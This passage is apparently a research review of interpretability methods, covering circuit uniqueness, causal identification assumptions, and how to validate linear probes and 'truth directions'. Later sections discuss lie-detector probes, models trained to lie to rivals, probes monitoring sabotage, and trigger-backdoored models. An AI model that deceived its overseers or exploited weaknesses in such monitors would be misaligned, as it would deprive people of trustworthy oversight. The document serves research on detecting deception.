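1. Trained networks predict new data extremely well. This would be a miracle if their internal structures didn't correspond at least roughly to structures in the world. So a trained network contains an explanation that researchers can look for.
2. Suppose a researcher's interpretation successfully predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions confirm that those activations are representations. It would be a miracle if the interpretation didn't roughly match the ur-explanation.

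They then conclude that ur-explanations exist and are unique. But the first step supports only their existence, and the second assumes that no incompatible interpretation does equally well. If two incompatible interpretations make the same successful predictions, at least one of them succeeds without being true, which is a miracle in the argument's sense. If there are *k* such rivals and we have no reason to favour any of them, we can't give each a probability above 1/k.

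A better defence of uniqueness is that circuits that pass an ablation test may be incomplete without being false. The full account of the four-unit network is that it computes XOR by two routes and adds their results. An account that mentions only u₁ and u₂ can't predict v₁ and v₂, so it fails the requirement to match the activations at each layer. A network could therefore have one complete explanation even though weaker tests accept several partial ones. This defence works at a fixed level of detail, but complete accounts of the network's connections and of its algorithm would still be different explanations.

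Another response is that apparent rivals often have different targets. "The circuit of u₁ and u₂ computes XOR" and "the circuit of v₁ and v₂ computes XOR" are both true, and they conflict only if someone adds that nothing else in the network computes XOR. Two interpretations are also both correct in Sun and Toneva's network with two circuits side by side.

But this response doesn't resolve every disagreement. "The last step is *or*" and "the last step is *exclusive or*" are claims about the same step, and one of them is false. We could discover which because we had already fixed which units to swap. Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that if any alignment map is allowed, incompatible algorithms can pass every interchange test, so researchers need to restrict the maps before they can find out which algorithm is wrong.

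### Is uniqueness necessary?

Some researchers think an interpretation doesn't have to be unique if it is useful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this pragmatic view and treats an explanation as a simpler model used to answer chosen questions about a network. To evaluate an explanation, a researcher has to specify the questions, how often each comes up, what forms of explanation are permitted, and how to measure errors.

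Whether rival circuits are equally good then depends on which questions we ask. If we only ask what the four-unit network outputs on ordinary inputs, both circuits are always right. But suppose we ask what it outputs when we disable u₁ and u₂. Someone who thinks these two units alone produce the output will predict 0 on every input. That is right for (0, 0) and (1, 1) but wrong for the other two inputs, where the network still outputs 1.

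Méloux and colleagues similarly say that uniqueness may not be necessary for prediction or control, but that its absence is a problem if we expect interpretability to provide understanding. The last example suggests that it can be a problem for control too. An engineer trying to remove an unwanted behaviour could disable a perfectly faithful circuit and find that the behaviour was still there. The engineer needs to know about every route that can produce the behaviour, even without a unique description of the network.

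Méloux and colleagues also suggest making the tests stricter or requiring an explanation to pass several. They leave open whether some ambiguity would remain no matter what the criteria were, as it may in other sciences.

### Stating what a causal claim assumes

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should say what would have to be true for their evidence to support the mechanism they propose, whatever they think about uniqueness. They call these conditions *identification assumptions*, a term from econometrics, where authors routinely state them. Their slogan is "Validation is not identification". A good score shows what happened after an intervention, but the researcher still has to explain why this result supports one mechanism and not another.

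| Usual evidence | An assumption it does not test |
|---|---|
| Replacing activations changes the output | The replacement did not work through a dormant or parallel pathway |
| An algorithm has a high interchange score | The search found a real match and not one it created |
| Amplifying a feature changes behaviour | The feature is one of the model's own basic units |

The last assumption looks doubtful. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study by Patrick Leask and colleagues, who compared sparse autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one, so the list of "basic" features depended partly on the size the researchers chose.

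Lin and Liu want papers to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

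Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five papers treated a score as support for a causal claim without treating the two as separate questions, and another three did so partially. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is.

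A second audit covered 30 papers and again found no such section. But it adds little to the first on this point, because its two coders saw only the abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, and would have missed a section in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed assumptions.

Lin and Liu use the indirect object circuit as an example. They think Wang and colleagues should have stated their assumptions, including that the circuit contains every route to the answer and that patching doesn't activate parallel circuits. The criticism is a little unfair about the first assumption, because Wang and colleagues designed their completeness test to detect missing routes and reported that the circuit failed the hardest version of that test. The test doesn't address the second assumption.

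Some object that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need the standards of causal science. Lin and Liu reply that their rules apply only to papers that use causal language, and that other papers can avoid it. They answer the objection that formal rules are premature by saying that the rules don't require any particular theory of causation. They are more concerned that authors would paste in the same list of assumptions every time, so they ask reviewers to look for assumptions that an experiment could refute. For the claim that u₁ and u₂ are responsible for XOR, a useful disclosure would be "no other units can produce the answer". Anyone could then disable u₁ and u₂ and find that the assumption is false.

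## What does a successful probe show?

Interpretations based on probes can have rivals, as circuits can. A probe may predict a property accurately by detecting a different property that usually occurs with it, and the network may use neither.

The commonest kind of probe is linear. It takes the activations *h* at one layer, usually at the last word of a text, and computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

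Here *w* has one weight for each activation, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for texts that have the property and close to 0 for the rest. We can picture *w* as a direction in activation space, and w · h as a measure of how far the activations lie along it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares several probes, including the *mass-mean* probe, which does not need this training. Its direction is the average of the activations for texts with the property minus the average for texts without it. When the property is truth, researchers call the direction a *truth direction*.

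People cite successful probes in support of three different claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| We can decode the property from the activations | Accurate predictions on new inputs, better than simple baselines achieve |
| The network uses the information | Changing the information changes the output in the expected way |
| The state stands for the property | Both of the above, cases that separate the property from its rivals, and a standard by which the state could be wrong |

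The evidence for the last claim roughly matches Harding's conditions of information, use and possible misrepresentation. By contrast, *Neural Networks and Denotation* (Allen, 2021) says that a set of neurons "denotes" a property whenever a model trained on those neurons predicts the property better than a chosen threshold. Under this definition, the last claim is no stronger than the first.

Allen's own experiment shows that a probe's high accuracy can mean little. He trained a network to predict which piece a chess player would move, then trained probes for other facts about the board. A linear probe for whether White still had enough pieces to win was 99% accurate. But White had too few in only 0.06% of positions, so always answering "enough" would be right 99.94% of the time. The probe's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well it finds the rare cases without false alarms,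 was 0.0014.

### Random labels as a control

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict these tags. The tags have nothing to do with English, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

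| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP is barely more accurate than the linear probe on parts of speech but much better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may have been more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

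Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), agree that probes need baselines but object to the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation, unlike in any natural task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that random tags may still be recoverable from the activations. If the activations identify the word, they also determine its tag, so a high control score partly reflects the activations and not just the probe.

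A better control preserves the shortcut that a particular dataset offers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning into another run would make that run succeed. Copying states from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. They scored probes by *AUROC*, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they were detecting more than position.

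### Floors and ceilings

The data processing inequality implies that activations can't contain more information about a property of the input than the input itself does. A successful probe is therefore interesting only if the network has computed the property or made it easier to decode.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe with two reference points. The *floor* is the score that a chosen set of simple inputs already allows, and the *ceiling* is the best possible score from the full input. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

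U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A score of 0.6 is a fifth of the way from the floor to the ceiling if the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 1, but it reaches the ceiling if the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 0.6.

Garg applied this to well-known probes of language models. The floors came from surface features, such as short sequences of letters or words, and Garg set the ceilings to 1.

| Property | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
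|---|---|---|---|
| Othello board, as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello board, as mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| A user's age, gender, education or income group | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | Too little headroom to tell |

In the board game Othello, a move can flip the opponent's discs to the player's colour. A simple baseline ignores these flips and uses only who placed each disc. A linear probe for black and white does worse than this baseline, so its 74% accuracy is no evidence that the network, which saw only lists of moves, keeps track of the flips. A linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" provides much better evidence because it does far better than the baseline.

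The probes for user attributes used conversations in which a role-played user was written to reveal the attribute. Word counts alone predict the attribute almost as well as the activations do, so these conversations can't show whether the model represents its user.

In most of the datasets used to test truth probes, a baseline that used only the wording of the statements had near-chance accuracy. The exceptions were statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, where the baseline was 97–99% accurate. Testing on a different kind of statement removes that advantage. A baseline trained on number comparisons did no better than guessing on Spanish translations, while the truth probes were 97% accurate.

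The reference points also help explain why scores change. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, and probed them for a statistic the task requires. On a new distribution of studies, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the new data also contained less information about the statistic, so the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78% of the headroom on the original distribution and 82% on the new one, so the lower score doesn't mean the representation got worse.

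Researchers can also design data that removes a shortcut. For instance, *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) balances its labels so that the answer alone does not predict the label. But baselines and balanced datasets address only the shortcuts that researchers thought of.

### Two properties that usually agree

Suppose we train a probe on 1,000 statements to detect whether a statement is true (property P). Another property, Q, is whether people often say the statement. P and Q agree on 950 of the statements. The other 50 are popular errors and little-known facts.

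| What the probe does | Right on the 950 | Right on the 50 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks Q exactly | 950 | 0 | 95% |
| Tracks P, with random errors | About 902 | About 48 | 95% |
| Follows P on 20 of the 50 and Q on the rest | 950 | 20 | 97% |

Two of these probes have the same accuracy, though only one detects truth. The probe in the last row has the best score, but when truth and popularity conflict, it follows popularity more often than truth. Only the 50 cases where the two conflict can reveal this, and a random sample of 100 new statements would contain about five such cases. Researchers therefore have to collect them deliberately and score them separately.

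### The early truth directions

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a way to look for truth without labels. They paired statements with their negations and searched for a direction in the network's activations that gave each pair probabilities that added up to 1 and were not both close to ½. Truth satisfies these conditions, but so does any other property that a statement has exactly when its negation lacks it, such as being believed by a particular person.

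In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained non-linear probes on statements labelled true or false. B. A. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that these probes failed on negated versions of the statements, which a truth detector should handle. Also in 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported linear directions that separated true from false statements across topics and sentence structures, and supported them with interventions. They also tested whether the directions only tracked how probable a text was.

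Later work partly explains the conflicting results. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on new sentences of this form, but between layers 4 and 10 they ranked negated sentences almost exactly backwards. A probe that only detects whether the city is paired with the right country would make the same error, because "Paris is not in France" still contains a matching pair. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both forms.

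Probes could also decode truth only in much later layers for arithmetic and for claims about how many cities in a list belong to a country. A claim about a model's "truth direction" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer and the kind of statement.

### True, or true according to the model?

A model usually judges its correct answers to be correct, so correctness and the model's own judgement are a real example of P and Q. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) collects cases where the two conflict. Four language models answered questions about mathematics and films, and each then judged its own answers. The conflicts were correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it accepted, such as "197" for 14 × 14.

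Lu built mass-mean directions from correct and incorrect answers in one subject and tested them on conflicts in the other, where the model had endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. In all eight tests, an endorsed wrong answer was more likely than not to score higher than a rejected correct one, with probabilities from 0.567 to 0.874. The directions followed the model's judgement, although Lu had used only correctness labels to build them. Lu also tried to separate a direction for correctness from one for the model's judgement. The judgement direction always carried over to the other subject, but the correctness direction always ranked the conflicts in the wrong order.

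The study covers models with up to 14 billion parameters, and only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. A model's "yes" may also express commitment to an answer it has already given rather than an assessment of it.

Whether a probe should follow the model's judgement depends on the probe's purpose. Someone who sincerely says something false is not lying, so a lie detector should follow what the model treats as true. A probe that warns users about factual errors should not, because it would then miss errors the model makes confidently.

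### Likely, obedient or in character

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on data where truth conflicts with other properties. The closest of these to "what people usually say" is how likely a statement is. They showed Llama 3.3 70B a scoring rule that rewarded false answers, along with examples of such answers, so that the next false answer became more likely than the true one. A probe trained on plain factual statements, in the manner of Marks and Tegmark, still had an AUROC of 0.982. Another, trained by instructing the model to be honest or dishonest, scored 0.399. So some truth probes follow likelihood and others don't. This test concerns what is likely in one prompt, however, and says little about popular misconceptions.

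The probe that did so well on likelihood scored only 0.070 when the true answer disobeyed an instruction. The model was told to answer questions such as "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The true answers broke this rule, as in "(13)", and the false answers followed it, as in "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes mostly ranked the false answers above the true ones, and the exception had the opposite orientation in other tests too.

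The researchers also had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Most probes distinguished the characters' false answers from the model's ordinary true ones, but they could have done this by detecting the instruction to play a character. When von Klinski and colleagues put both kinds of answer after the same instruction, some probes failed. The score of one probe, which uses activations from the model's reply to "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

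They then trained a new probe on data that included instructions to give wrong answers. It scored 0.976 on the characters and 1.000 on the tests for likelihood, obedience and the character's beliefs. The result on characters is better evidence than the perfect scores, which are unsurprising because the training data were designed to separate truth from such properties. The tests probably don't cover every property that a probe could track instead of truth, since the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 31B was nearly perfect on all three but scored only 0.171 on characters.

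In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) suggest why probes succeed on some new datasets but fail on others. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 when a model changed its answer to agree with the user, or when it was told to play a dishonest person, so that false statements were expected. A probe trained on all the data did well everywhere. Ying and colleagues conclude that both general and specialised truth directions exist, and that training on one kind of data can find a mixture of them. If so, there is no single answer to what "the" truth direction stands for.

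### When the training data can't decide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a case where two properties agree on every training example. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the secret bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally prompts could be detecting either. With a rival, they are always opposite, so if the probe's AUROC for the bit is *a*, its AUROC for the required answer is 1 − *a*.

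Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. A "truth" probe trained on allies at the last layer then had an AUROC of 0.006 with rivals. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be decoded, and the first probe's failure doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have detected a copy of the bit from the prompt, so its score doesn't establish what the model believed.

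Comparing probes across prompts can create a similar illusion. Jayabahu trained one probe on a particular wording of the instructions and another on a reference wording, then tested both on the first wording. Both were perfect with allies, but with rivals one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Since the prompt and the model were the same for both, this gap came only from the difference in training.

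### Probes as monitors

Probes can be good detectors even when it is unclear what they detect. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on up to 152,980 examples and tested them on much larger models than the studies above. On Qwen3.5-397B, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did. Probes also detected politically motivated falsehoods, where models developed in China repeat the government's position, and the best kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.98.

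A monitor must be able to decode the property in the situations where people will use it, but the network doesn't have to use the decoded direction. Barez and colleagues discuss a 2024 experiment with models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A direction built from the answers "yes" and "no" to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" detected the misbehaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. According to the original researchers, this worked because activations with and without the trigger were so far apart that many directions separated them. The success therefore doesn't show that the direction stands for danger. A probe of this kind that von Klinski and colleagues tried, built from the question "Are you a helpful AI?", scored only 0.549 on the characters with false beliefs.

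### Erasing the decoded property

Harding's test of use involves erasing the decoded property. If *w* has length 1, the simplest way to do this is to remove the part of the activations that lies along it:

h′ = h − (w · h)w.

The probe's weighted sum is then 0 for every input. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues used erasure in a method called *amnesic probing*. They found that how well a probe decodes a property need not correlate with how much the property matters for the task.

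Erasing a property from a network's activations is a reliable test of whether the network uses it only if the erasure is complete. Suppose a network records a property in two units, *u* and *v*, and later layers use only *v*. A probe that relies on *u* alone can be perfectly accurate, but erasing its direction won't change the output, even though the network uses the property. Researchers can check for remaining information by training a new probe on the altered activations. Ying and colleagues did this repeatedly and found at least five truth directions at right angles to one another, each accurate across many kinds of data, so removing one doesn't remove the information.

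Erasure also has to be selective, because a change in the output may come from damage to something else. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares several erasures of the same size. The paper studies a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B while the model judges statements after being instructed to answer incorrectly. It ranks the features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely they align with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responds to them. Only 12 features appear in the top 100 of both rankings.

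| 16 features removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13% |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

Features that mattered only to the probe affected its output much more than the shared features did, but affected the model's answers less. A probe's weights alone are therefore a poor guide to what the model uses.

A weak probe does not show that a state is unimportant, either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, probes could recover little about the count from the activations for the objects, but replacing those activations changed the answer. In the last layer, replacing them no longer changed the answer, although probes could read the count from them.

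### Changing the decoded property

Researchers can also *steer* the model by adding a multiple of *w* to its activations instead of erasing the property. This tests a more specific prediction, because moving a state towards "true" should have a particular effect. But Barez and colleagues warn that steering may change several features at once or work through unintended pathways. Interchange interventions have the second problem too, since they can give misleading results by activating a dormant pathway.

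The directions that decode a property best do not always steer a model best. In the secret-bit game, Jayabahu added the perfectly accurate direction to the activations of the model that always lied to rivals, but at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. Ying and colleagues measured how much different truth directions made a model favour correct answers over incorrect ones. Most of the specialised directions slightly increased this preference, while the general direction slightly reduced it. However, the test questions were all factual, which may have suited the specialised directions.

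Even successful steering may not show that the network uses the property. If we push every run towards "the bit is 1" and the model answers "1" more often, it may be using the bit, or the push may only favour that answer. Jayabahu notes that this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The same doubt applies to what the shared features in Gemma represent. The model was instructed to answer incorrectly, and in a sample of 800 statements, removing these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues interpret this as the loss of a truth signal. But if the model lied by reversing a truth signal, losing that signal should have pushed its answers towards "True". This prediction isn't strict, because the model followed the instruction on only about 60% of statements, but the result fits at least as well with features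 that simply favour the word "True".

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by changing the state from "true" to "false" under both honest and deceptive instructions. If the model uses the state as a record of truth, an honest answer should change from "True" to "False" and a deceptive one from "False" to "True". If the state only makes one word more likely, both answers should shift towards the same word.
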